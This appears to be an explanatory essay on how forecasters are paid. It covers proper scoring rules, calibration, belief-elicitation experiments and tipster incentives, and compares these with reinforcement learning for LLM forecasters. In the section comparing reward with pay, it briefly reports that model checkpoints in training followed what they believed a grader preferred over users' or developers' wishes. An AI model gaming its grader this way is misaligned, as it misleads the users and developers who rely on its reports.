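# How forecasters are paid, and what this implies for training AI predictors

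## What is a forecaster paid for, and how is training a model like paying one?

A probability forecast is a stated chance, between 0 and 1, that a defined event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain on Saturday or a 15% chance that a central bank raises its rate in March. Weather services, betting tipsters, stock analysts, economists and tournament contestants all make predictions for money or prizes, though many never state a number (a tipster names a horse, an analyst writes "buy"). In the last few years, researchers have also begun to train large language models to forecast real events using reinforcement learning, which gives each answer a numerical reward and makes the kinds of answer with higher rewards more common.

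Paying a forecaster and training a model both raise a problem of incentives. Few forecasters earn their living from accuracy alone, and even a payment that depends only on forecasts and outcomes can reward a forecaster for reporting a number they don't believe. The problem was known by 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of how researchers assess predicted probabilities, recounts Brier's remark that nobody could "game" it.

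### The buyer, the forecaster and ten Saturdays

The organiser of an outdoor market might pay a forecaster each week to estimate the chance of rain on Saturday. The forecaster studies the charts and forms a private belief, say 70%, then sends a report that may or may not match it. The organiser sees the report on Thursday and the weather on Saturday, but never sees the belief, and so cannot pay for honesty directly. The payment has to depend on something the organiser can observe, such as the report and the weather, how persuasive the report is, or how many other people buy it.

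A forecaster must also report before the outcome is known. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, accept a forecast only if it is based on information available before the decision. This needs checking when the forecaster is a language model, because its training text may already contain the result, and the model could then recall it instead of predicting it.

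The organiser can learn very little about a forecaster from one Saturday. If the forecaster says 70% and the day stays dry, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. As Xu and colleagues point out, about 30% of events with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 0.7 do not happen. Judging a forecaster requires a record, such as the short one below for three invented forecasters.

| Saturday | Rain? | Anna | Boris | Clara |
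|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | no | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 7 | yes | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 8 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 9 | yes | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | no | 50% | 20% | 5% |

A forecaster is calibrated when the chances they state match how often the events happen, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Anna said 50% ten times, and it rained five times. Boris said 80% on five Saturdays, four of which were wet, and 20% on the other five, one of which was wet. Both are perfectly calibrated on this record. Clara is not, since it rained on only 80% of the days she gave 95% and on 20% of the days she gave 5%.

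The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated chance and observed frequency across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. It is zero for Anna and Boris and 15 percentage points for Clara. But ten Saturdays are far too few to trust these figures. Even if Boris's 80% is exactly right, five such days will include exactly four wet ones only about 41% of the time. On much longer records, ECE does detect real faults. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that leading models, asked about events on prediction markets, stated probabilities above the observed frequencies. Versions that reasoned at length had a higher ECE, apparently because the extra reasoning raised their confidence without adding evidence.

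Calibration alone is not worth much to the organiser. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her report is the same every week. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the general point that a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency is perfectly calibrated, and is the only calibrated forecaster with no discrimination.

Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, whatever numbers the forecaster uses. Boris's forecasts average 68% on the wet Saturdays and 32% on the dry ones, while Clara's average 77% and 23%. Clara's gap is wider, so she scores higher on a formal measure of discrimination such as the variance of those two averages, which is used in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026). But she has sorted the days exactly as Boris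 has. Her column would match his if each 95% were changed to 80% and each 5% to 20%.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives 0.25 as the score of someone who answers 50% to everything. That is Anna's average, while Boris averages 0.16 and Clara 0.1825. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on improving other people's forecasts, splits the average into two parts. The first is the mean squared calibration gap. The second, the refinement score, is the variance of the outcomes within each group of identical forecasts, which is what remains after the best possible relabelling. The sum is 0.0225 + 0.16 for Clara, 0 + 0.16 for Boris, and 0 + 0.25 for Anna.

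So Clara loses much less by exaggerating than Anna does by lacking information. Clara's fault is also easier to correct. An organiser with a long record of her forecasts can read her 95% as 80% and lose nothing, as long as she keeps exaggerating by the same amount. Relabelling Anna's forecasts can't add the information she lacks.

### What the money depends on

The organiser could pay any of the three in several ways, and forecasters in the wider world live on all of them:

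- Hit rate: the forecaster earns more for each call that comes true.
- Score: a formula turns each stated probability and its outcome into a number, and the payment follows the number.
- Rank: a contest pays the forecaster who finishes first, or the top few.
- Sales: customers pay for subscriptions to the forecasts, or pay commission on the trades that the forecasts prompt.
- Followers: an audience brings advertising and attention, whether or not anyone checks the record.
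- Reputation: a good name brings jobs and clients later on, and forecasters can often choose which of their results to publicise.

Boris and Clara have the same hit rate. If any forecast above 50% counts as predicting rain, each was right eight times in ten, so hit rate gives Clara no reason to move from 95% to 80%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for considering more than a model's top answer in *AlphaBet*, a system that trains a language model to forecast: two forecasts can favour the same outcome but give it very different probabilities.

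Pay also affects how hard a forecaster looks. A flat weekly fee gives forecasters no reason to lie, but also no reason to study the charts. Ye and colleagues formalise this distinction for a model that does its own research. The information gap is the distance between the best possible forecast given everything published by a certain date and the best possible forecast given what the model actually found. The reporting gap is the distance between that second forecast and the number the model states. They show that a suitable reward penalises the sum of the two gaps, so a better total alone does not reveal whether the model searched better or reported better. The kind of honesty that matters for Anna, Boris and Clara concerns the reporting gap.

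### How reinforcement learning works

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, which training adjusts.

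Reinforcement learning begins by sampling several complete answers to one question. Each answer is called a rollout. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a study of models that predict how much faster a rewritten program will run, defines a rollout as one sampled chain of reasoning that ends in a forecast. A rollout can include many steps. In AlphaBet, the model searches a news archive that holds nothing published after the forecast date, reads articles, and runs calculations if needed before giving its probabilities.

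A separate program then computes a reward for each rollout. In *FutureWorld* (2026), where a model forecasts events that are still open and the training waits for the real outcomes, the reward is the negative of the Brier score:

reward = −(stated probability − outcome)²

A rollout that ends without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible value. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that rollouts that scored above their group's average become more likely and those that scored below it become less likely. AlphaBet and FutureWorld both use a version of this procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

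Suppose four rollouts on one question end in forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, with an average of −0.075, so the update favours the forecasts of 80% and 90%. If the event had not happened, the rewards would have been −0.36, −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, with an average of −0.575, and the update would have favoured 60% and 70%, so neither outcome singles out 70%.

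Suppose the model sees many questions with similar evidence, and 70% of the events happen. On average, rollouts that forecast 70% score 0.015 above their group's average, those that forecast 60% or 80% score 0.005 above it, and those that forecast 90% score 0.025 below it. If each update is proportional to these differences, the strongest push is towards 70%. This push is weak compared with the noise of any single outcome, which is one reason such training needs many events. AlphaBet's training set has 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, and the model forecasts most of them on more than one date. All the events date from after the underlying model's release, so the model cannot have memorised their outcomes.

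### Where reward resembles pay, and where it does not

Training a model to forecast is like paying a forecaster, with reward in place of money. The developer plays the role of the market organiser, the model is the forecaster, and the probability at the end of a rollout is the report. Both the developer and the organiser have to write a formula based on things they can observe, and both then get more of whatever the formula rewards, including things they did not intend.

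Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, draw this comparison directly, starting from human forecasters. In their account, society wants forecasts that help it, a platform chooses a formula meant to capture accuracy, and forecasters pursue their own reward, which may include prestige or prize money as well as the platform's points. A badly chosen formula resembles what AI researchers call a reward specification problem, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing. Forecasters who care about something other than the formula are closer to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the person hired has different aims from the person hiring. Sempere and Lawsen note that the likeness is limited, because platforms do not build their forecasters from scratch; human forecasters are "merely repurposed or incentivized".

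That difference sets the first limit on the parallel. A forecaster who is offered a wage knows the terms before starting work, can refuse them, and can change the next report on the day the terms change. A model in ordinary reinforcement learning isn't told the terms. The training algorithm receives the reward after the rollout is over and uses it to change the weights. If the developer rewrites the reward formula, the model's forecasts stay the same until enough new rollouts have moved the weights. Reward selects among behaviours that the model already shows at least occasionally, so if no rollout contains a forecast of 70%, no reward can directly make that forecast more common.

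Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it, and that a trained system need not care about reward at all. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin will probably end up with habits about rubbish, and has no particular reason to go after the reward button. This seems right as a description of the mechanism, but we need experiments to find out what a model ends up pursuing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training often followed what they believed a grader preferred over what users or developers preferred.

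The human side of the contrast needs some softening too, because pay can also change behaviour without anyone choosing to change. In *Unconscious Economics*, Lagerros distinguishes three ways an incentive changes behaviour. People may pursue the payment deliberately. They may drift towards whatever has worked for them before, without noticing. Or they may not change at all, while those who already behaved profitably prosper and crowd out the rest. Lagerros gives the example of online video makers whose income depends on views, where those with a natural taste for lurid titles gain viewers and influence without deciding to be lurid. A trade of tipsters could fill up with sincere Claras in the same way. Sempere and Lawsen apply all three routes to forecasting platforms, where a flawed score can also mislead people who treat it as accurate feedback on their judgement.

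Drift and crowding-out closely resemble what happens to a model in training, which helps to sort out which findings about people should carry over. Some findings depend on a forecaster who reads the rules, anticipates rivals and plans around them, and those need fresh evidence before anyone applies them to a model. Others depend only on which report earns the most on average under a given formula. That is a fact about the formula, and a person can find the report by calculation, while training may find it by trial and error.

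The test for both is therefore whether a forecaster who believes 70% would do best by saying 70%. For a person, doing best means expecting the highest payment, whatever form it takes. For a model, it means that on questions where the evidence it has gathered supports 70%, rollouts with a forecast of 70% earn a higher average reward than rollouts with any other forecast.

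## Which payments make the true probability the best report?

Suppose the market organiser pays the forecaster a dollar for each Saturday, minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% then earns 70 cents if it rains and 30 cents if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% does better by reporting 100%, even though a forecast closer to the outcome always earns more. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents on average. Reporting 100% earns the full dollar on 70% of such Saturdays and nothing on the others, which averages 70 cents.

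Each point added to the forecast gains a cent if it rains and loses a cent if it stays dry, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not expects to earn the most by forecasting 100%. Even Clara, who says 95% when the record supports 80%, would earn more on average by saying 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a version of this payment called the linear score and classes it as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

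A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from reporting 70%, against 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Because the error is squared, the effect of raising the report by one point depends on the current report. At 70%, one more point reduces the loss by about 0.006 if it rains and increases it by about 0.014 if it stays dry. Weighted by their 70% and 30% probabilities, these changes cancel.

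The table gives the average score for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, under five rules and four possible reports. The Brier score is negated so that higher is better for every rule.

| Rule | Says 50% | Says 70% | Says 90% | Says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Log | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |
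| Spherical | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Hit rate is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't raise their expected score by naming the less likely outcome, but every report above 50% for the more likely outcome earns the same score.

### Why the Brier, log and spherical scores work

Write p for the forecaster's belief and r for the report. The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

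The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when r equals p, so p is the single best report. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, the last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The log score pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r expects p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r) on average. The slope of this average in r is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the average is highest at r = p. A forecaster who reports 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount under the log score, while the largest possible Brier loss is 1.

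The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). It is strictly proper, which we can see by drawing the belief as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow with coordinates (r, 1 − r). The division scales the report arrow to length one, which puts its tip on a circle (a sphere, when there are more than two outcomes). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is largest when they point the same way, which happens only when r = p.

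Weather services often want to know how much better a forecaster does than a simple reference, such as the long-run frequency of rain. The usual skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average loss to the reference's average loss. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this kind are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

Suppose it rains on 20% of Saturdays in the long run, and the organiser pays for skill on a single Saturday. The reference forecast of 20% has a Brier loss of 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Dividing the forecaster's loss by the reference's makes an error on a dry day count sixteen times as much as the same error on a wet one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% would therefore do best to report about 13%. The distortion shrinks over many forecasts, because one Saturday's weather hardly changes the reference's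 average loss. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from reporting something other than one's true belief becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### One construction for all of them

Every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event comes from a function G whose graph curves upward between 0 and 1, like a hanging chain. Mathematicians call such a function strictly convex. A forecaster who reports r receives

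payment = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and G′(r) is the slope of the graph at r. For a forecaster who believes p, the average value of y is p, so the expected payment is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r). Geometrically, this is the height at p of the straight line that touches the graph at r. Such a line lies below an upward-curving graph everywhere except at the point of contact. The expected payment therefore reaches G(p) if the report is p, and falls short of it otherwise.

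The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected payment plotted against p is a straight line. If honesty is always best, an honest forecaster's expected payment at each p is the highest value on any of these lines, so its graph never curves downward.

The Brier score comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), the log score from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the spherical score from G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²). For hit rate, G is the larger of p and 1 − p. Its graph is a V, so a line that touches one side touches all of it, and every report on that side earns the same.

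Brier proposed the squared score in 1950, and Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1956 McCarthy stated the general result, that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", but left out the proofs, as *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts. Savage built a theory of personal probability around such rules in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous proof for forecasts of almost any kind of quantity in a standard 2007 article. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) treats their theorem as the complete characterisation of these rules.

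### What curvature does

The organiser still has to choose among infinitely many curves. Every strictly proper rule makes the true probability the best report, but the rules differ in how much a forecaster loses by reporting something else. The loss depends on how sharply G bends. For a small misreport, the expected loss is about half the curvature, G″(p), times the square of the misreport.

The Brier score has the same curvature everywhere, so misreporting by one percentage point reduces the expected payment by 0.0001 whatever the forecaster believes. The curvature of the log score is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Under the log score, a forecaster who believes 50% but reports 51% reduces their expected payment by 0.0002. One who believes 1% but reports 2% reduces it by about 0.003, roughly sixteen times as much. An organiser who cares about the difference between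 a 1% and a 2% chance of a flood therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

One forecast buyer might cancel an event if the chance of rain is above 40%, another if it is above 10%, and each loses something when the forecast leads to the wrong decision. Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score is equivalent to a weighted total of such losses over all possible cut-offs, where the curvature gives the weight on each. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally, while the log score puts extra weight on buyers who act on very small or very large probabilities.

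Curvature also determines how much research a forecaster will do. Better information pushes beliefs towards 0 or 1, and a more sharply curved G pays more for that movement. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) cite Osband (1989) as the first work they know of that treats scoring rules as pay for gathering information. They ask which proper rule produces the most precise forecast for a given average payment.

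In their model, the forecaster must state the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Today the forecaster can flip the coin any number of times, at a fixed cost per flip. After 7 heads in 10 flips, for instance, the forecaster should put the chance of heads at 8/12, or 67%. After n flips, one more flip raises the expected payment by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), and a sensible forecaster stops when that increase falls below the cost of a flip.

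Suppose each flip costs 1% of what a perfectly informed forecaster would earn on average. By this approximation, a forecaster paid by the log score flips about 16 times, whatever the coin's bias. A forecaster paid by the Brier score flips about 17 times if the coin is fair, but only 7 or 8 times if it lands heads 95% of the time. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters less reason to research questions where one outcome is much more likely.

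Neyman and colleagues compare the rules using an index that is proportional to the forecaster's average error when flips are cheap. The index is 0.253 for the best possible rule, 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. For the same average pay, the Brier score therefore leaves an average error about 10% larger than the best rule does. The size of the budget matters more than the choice of rule, but the error falls slowly as pay rises. It is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the payment, so halving the error takes sixteen times the pay.

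*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) models effort differently and reaches a different answer. In its model, the forecaster either does the research or skips it, and the payments must stay within fixed limits. When the forecast is a single number, the best rule is a bet on whether the truth lies above or below the starting estimate. For someone who starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, that bet is the hit rate. It gives the strongest incentive to find out which outcome is more likely, but none to report whether the chance is 70% or 95%, so an organiser who wants both the research and the number has to compromise.

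### What the proofs assume

The proofs compare average payments, which determine the best report only under certain conditions. The payment must depend on the forecaster's own score, not on finishing first. The report also must not affect the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that when it does, no strictly proper rule in its model makes honest reporting the best policy, except possibly when the forecaster's belief is exactly 50%. Two further conditions concern what money is worth to the forecaster.

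A dollar must be worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. Suppose she also sells ice cream at the market, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a wet Saturday as after a dry one. Under the Brier score, she will give the wet outcome double weight, so if she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her best report is 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. The organiser cannot detect this from the report. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that any one report is consistent with infinitely many combinations of belief and private stake, some with a belief above the report and some below. Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no scoring rule solves the problem unless the organiser knows exactly how the forecaster values money.

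The forecaster must also be risk-neutral, which means valuing each extra dollar equally, so that a second $50 is as welcome as the first. Most people are somewhat risk-averse and would accept a slightly lower average income for a steadier one. Suppose the organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score) and the forecaster again believes the probability is 70%, but values money by its square root, a common way to model moderate risk aversion.

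| Report | Paid if it rains | Paid if dry | Average payment | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 | 8.820 |
| 65% | $87.75 | $57.75 | $78.75 | 8.837 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 | 8.660 |

Saying 65% lowers the forecaster's average payment by 25 cents and narrows the gap between the two payments from $40 to $30. The narrower gap is worth more than the 25 cents to this forecaster, and 65% is close to the best report. When the forecaster is more confident, the best report is further from the belief, in the direction of 50%. With a belief of 90%, the same forecaster does best by saying about 83%.

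One response is to let forecasters shade their reports and then undo the shading. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, first ask each person about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, using the Brier payment. If someone reports 65% when the known chance is 70%, the experimenter can read that person's later reports of 65% as 70%, much as the market organiser could relabel Clara's forecasts. The later questions have no known probability; an example in the experimental instructions is whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. The method requires each person to answer a long set of practice questions, and it assumes that people shade their answers about snow in the same way as their answers about dice, which may not be true.

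### Paying in lottery tickets

The other response is to pay the forecaster in chances of winning a fixed prize, as Hossain and Okui (2013) do in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The forecaster reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, the organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and awards the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number. The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the Brier score.

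With this scheme, a report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it stays dry. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 70%, that is a 79% chance of the prize overall, compared with 78.75% for a report of 65%. The percentages match the dollar amounts in the table above, but the forecaster now either wins the prize or doesn't, so risk aversion doesn't affect which report is best. Anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should want the 79% chance. Economists had already used lottery tickets this way, notably Roth and Malouf in a 1979 study of bargaining, and Allen had proposed an equivalent rule for probabilities in 1987. Hossain and Okui extended the idea to other kinds of forecast and to several theories of how people depart from expected-utility reasoning. The scheme still fails if the forecaster has a private stake in the event.

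The idea needed testing because Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink had found in 1999 that lottery payments made laboratory subjects behave less like risk-neutral people than money did. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), a working-paper version of Hossain and Okui's article, describes an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw the colours of all 100 balls in an urn, so they could work out the chance of drawing a certain colour by counting. They reported that chance once for money under the Brier rule and once for a lottery ticket.

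Reports typically missed the true chance by 13 percentage points under the money payment and 10 under the lottery payment (root-mean-square error). More risk-averse students gave answers closer to 50% under the money payment, while risk aversion made no detectable difference under the lottery. Both results fit the theory. But a statistical test also rejected perfect honesty under the lottery, so the lottery reduced the distortion without removing it. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) reports a close variant in which each person saw only one of the two payments, and the lottery still had an advantage.

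### Does explaining the payment make people more honest?

A scheme advertised as always rewarding honesty should do more than outperform the Brier rule. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) sets a more demanding test. If the incentives themselves produce honest reports, people who understand the incentives better should report more honestly.

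Danz and colleagues recruited 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh for the main experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer picked a red or a blue urn at random, and the screen showed the chance of red, such as 8 in 10. The first task was to state the chance that the urn was red, and the researchers counted any answer other than the chance on the screen as false. All the participants could win $8 under the lottery scheme, and all were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Some learned more than others about the size of the payments.

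| What participants knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how the prize draw works, in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Also the odds of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Also a calculator for the overall odds | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |

Showing people the odds nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Half of those who saw no odds gave the correct chance in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw them. False reports from people who saw the odds missed the true chance by 17 points on average. When the true chance was not 50%, 54% of these false reports fell between the true chance and 50%, and 33% fell between the true chance and the nearer extreme.

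A fifth group began with no odds on the screen but learned after each round what their chance of winning had been. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This is strong evidence that the payments caused the false reports, because confusion about the task should fade with practice.

Risk aversion does not explain why reports shifted toward 50%, because the lottery scheme should rule it out and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their errors. Part of the explanation is that people saw two odds, one for each urn, and had trouble combining them to find their overall chance of winning. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the false reports to this difficulty, based on the improvement with the calculator. Another part seems to be a preference for safety that the theory leaves out. Some participants said they stayed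 at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

Such hedging costs very little because of the shape of the Brier curve. When the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who reports it honestly wins the prize 84% of the time, and one who reports 70% wins 83% of the time. With an $8 prize, reporting 70% costs 8 cents on average, but it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Strict propriety guarantees that the honest report has the highest expected payment, but many people may not notice or care about such a small difference.

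To check that the payments were at fault and not the wording of the question, Danz and colleagues ran a test that didn't mention beliefs. They offered 162 people a list of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, and told them that the red ticket would count with a chance of 20% or 30%. The odds were the same as before. Most people did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. At 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the middle. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a later review by the same three economists, surveys many experiments that study behaviour inside a payment scheme and many that test its incentives directly.

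Incentives might matter more when forming a belief takes work than when the number is already on the screen. The experiment also included this harder task: after the first guess, participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and had to revise their estimate. When the correct revised chance was neither extreme nor close to the middle, people who knew the odds reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who did not.

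The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. Niederle and Vesterlund had found that men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest, after allowing for actual performance. When Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment without showing the odds, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women did. When they showed the odds, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the more confident men gave answers closer to the middle.

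Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This checks the analysis, but a new sample would be a stronger test. Danz and colleagues also found a similar pattern when the Brier payment was made in money. When the true chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among people who saw the payments and 25.6% among those who did not, with 60 people in each group.

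These results do not show that payment is useless. Every group in the main experiment was paid under the same scheme, and the organisers told the most honest group that accuracy would pay. They could say this truthfully because the rule was proper. Earlier studies also found that proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and that even improper rules produced better reports than no payment. More recent evidence is less favourable. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery scheme and another proper mechanism with unpaid questions online. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work, reports that the theoretical advantages of these mechanisms did not always produce better data.

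Danz and colleagues doubt that people always have an exact probability in mind. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) examines how to design payment rules for forecasters who do not. A simpler remedy is to ask a less precise question and make a false answer reduce the expected payment more. If the market organiser will cancel whenever the chance of rain is above 40%, the forecaster could choose between a prize that pays out if it rains and a fixed 40% chance of the same prize. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to win 70% of the time with the first option and 40% with the second. The organiser learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 40%, but a false answer now lowers this forecaster's chance of winning by 30 percentage points instead of one.

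## What do forecasters say when they are paid by their audience?

The market organiser could use a scoring rule because it recorded the forecasts and the weather and set the payment. Most people who buy forecasts don't keep such records or set the payment. A racing tipster's customers get the name of a horse, decide whether to bet, and rarely keep track of how the tips turn out. What earns the tipster money therefore depends on how the tips are sold.

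### Subscriptions, winners and followers

Tipsters who charge a flat subscription collect the same fee after a good month as after a bad one, so they can earn more only by attracting or keeping subscribers. Accuracy helps if customers can see it, but they mostly can't from one month's results. Suppose each recommended bet doubles the stake if it wins and has a 47.5% chance of winning. It then returns 95p per pound on average, about what a person picking at random might get from a bookmaker who keeps 5%. If a tipster recommends 20 such bets a month, the bets have roughly a one-in-three chance of making a profit overall in any given month. Of 1,000 tipsters with no skill, about 35 would have tips that made a profit three months running, and they could advertise that record.

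Some tipsters also misrepresent their records. *Betting and gaming tipsters*, advice from CAP, the committee that writes Britain's advertising code, describes the usual complaints that tipsters claim winners they never named, exaggerate the winnings, or pick out the weeks that went well. One tipster had quoted odds that a customer could not get even by calling as soon as the tip came out. CAP therefore expects tipsters who advertise past winners to have registered each tip with an independent body before the race. Registration makes the record easier to trust, but it doesn't change how tipsters are paid. A tipster who believes a horse has a 70% chance of winning earns nothing extra by saying 70%, and may lose customers to a rival who calls the horse a certainty.

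Charging only for winners can still reward a tipster for recommending bad bets. If the fee is £10 for a winner and nothing for a loser, the tipster's average income per customer depends only on the horse's chance of winning, so the most profitable tip for him is always the strongest favourite, however poor its odds. A horse with a 90% chance earns him £9 on average, even if the odds are so short that customers lose money by backing it.

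If customers instead hand over their winnings from a £10 stake, the incentive reverses. For bets that return an average of 95p per pound, the tipster's average income per customer is £10 × (0.95 − chance of winning), which is £2.50 for a 70% favourite and £9 for a 5% outsider. Under either arrangement, a tipster can make money without having an opinion about the race. With 800 customers and eight horses, the tipster can name each horse to 100 customers and collect from the 100 who were given the winner.

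Many tipsters now give their tips away and earn money from advertising, which pays more as they gain followers. The outcome of a race affects their income only through what followers remember of it. They earn the most by publishing whatever people like to read and share. Rewarding a language model for approval creates a similar incentive.

### A share of the customers' losses

Free tips often come with a link to a bookmaker. A tipster who brings in customers this way is called an affiliate, and many bookmakers pay affiliates a percentage of what those customers lose. The Irish Times' *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose* puts the usual share between 20% and 40%. On a 30% deal, a customer who loses €100 earns the tipster €30, and the tipster continues to earn from that customer's losses indefinitely.

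This gives the tipster a reason to prefer some bets to others. An accumulator combines several selections, called legs, and rolls the winnings from each into the next, so the bettor loses the whole stake if any leg fails. The bookmaker's margin therefore applies once per leg. If each leg returns 95p per pound on average, a five-leg accumulator returns 0.95⁵ of the stake, or about 77p per pound. The table assumes even-money legs and a 30% share.

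| Bet | Chance of winning | Average loss per £1 staked | Tipster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 47.5% | 5.0p | 1.5p |
| Two legs | 22.6% | 9.8p | 2.9p |
| Five legs | 2.4% | 22.6p | 6.8p |
| Ten legs | 0.06% | 40.1p | 12.0p |

A tipster with real knowledge does even worse by being honest. Suppose a tennis player has a 70% chance of winning, and the bookmaker returns £1.50 per pound bet on that player and £2.70 per pound bet on the opponent. On average, followers who back the favourite gain 5p per pound, which costs the tipster 1.5p, and followers who back the opponent lose 19p, which earns the tipster 5.7p. A tipster who believes the favourite has a 70% chance therefore earns more by recommending the opponent, at least until followers begin to leave.

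The tipster's pay also depends on how the contract treats months when followers win overall, which leave the tipster's balance with the bookmaker negative. Some bookmakers carry that debt into the next month, while others wipe it out. Suppose followers stake £1,000 between them on one tip in a month. If the bookmaker carries debts over, the tipster earns £15 on average from an even-money single and £68 from a five-leg accumulator. If the bookmaker wipes them out, the averages rise to about £158 and £293, because the tipster collects £300 when the followers lose and owes nothing when they win. With many tips in a month, wins and losses partly offset each other, so the tipster gains less from having debts wiped out.

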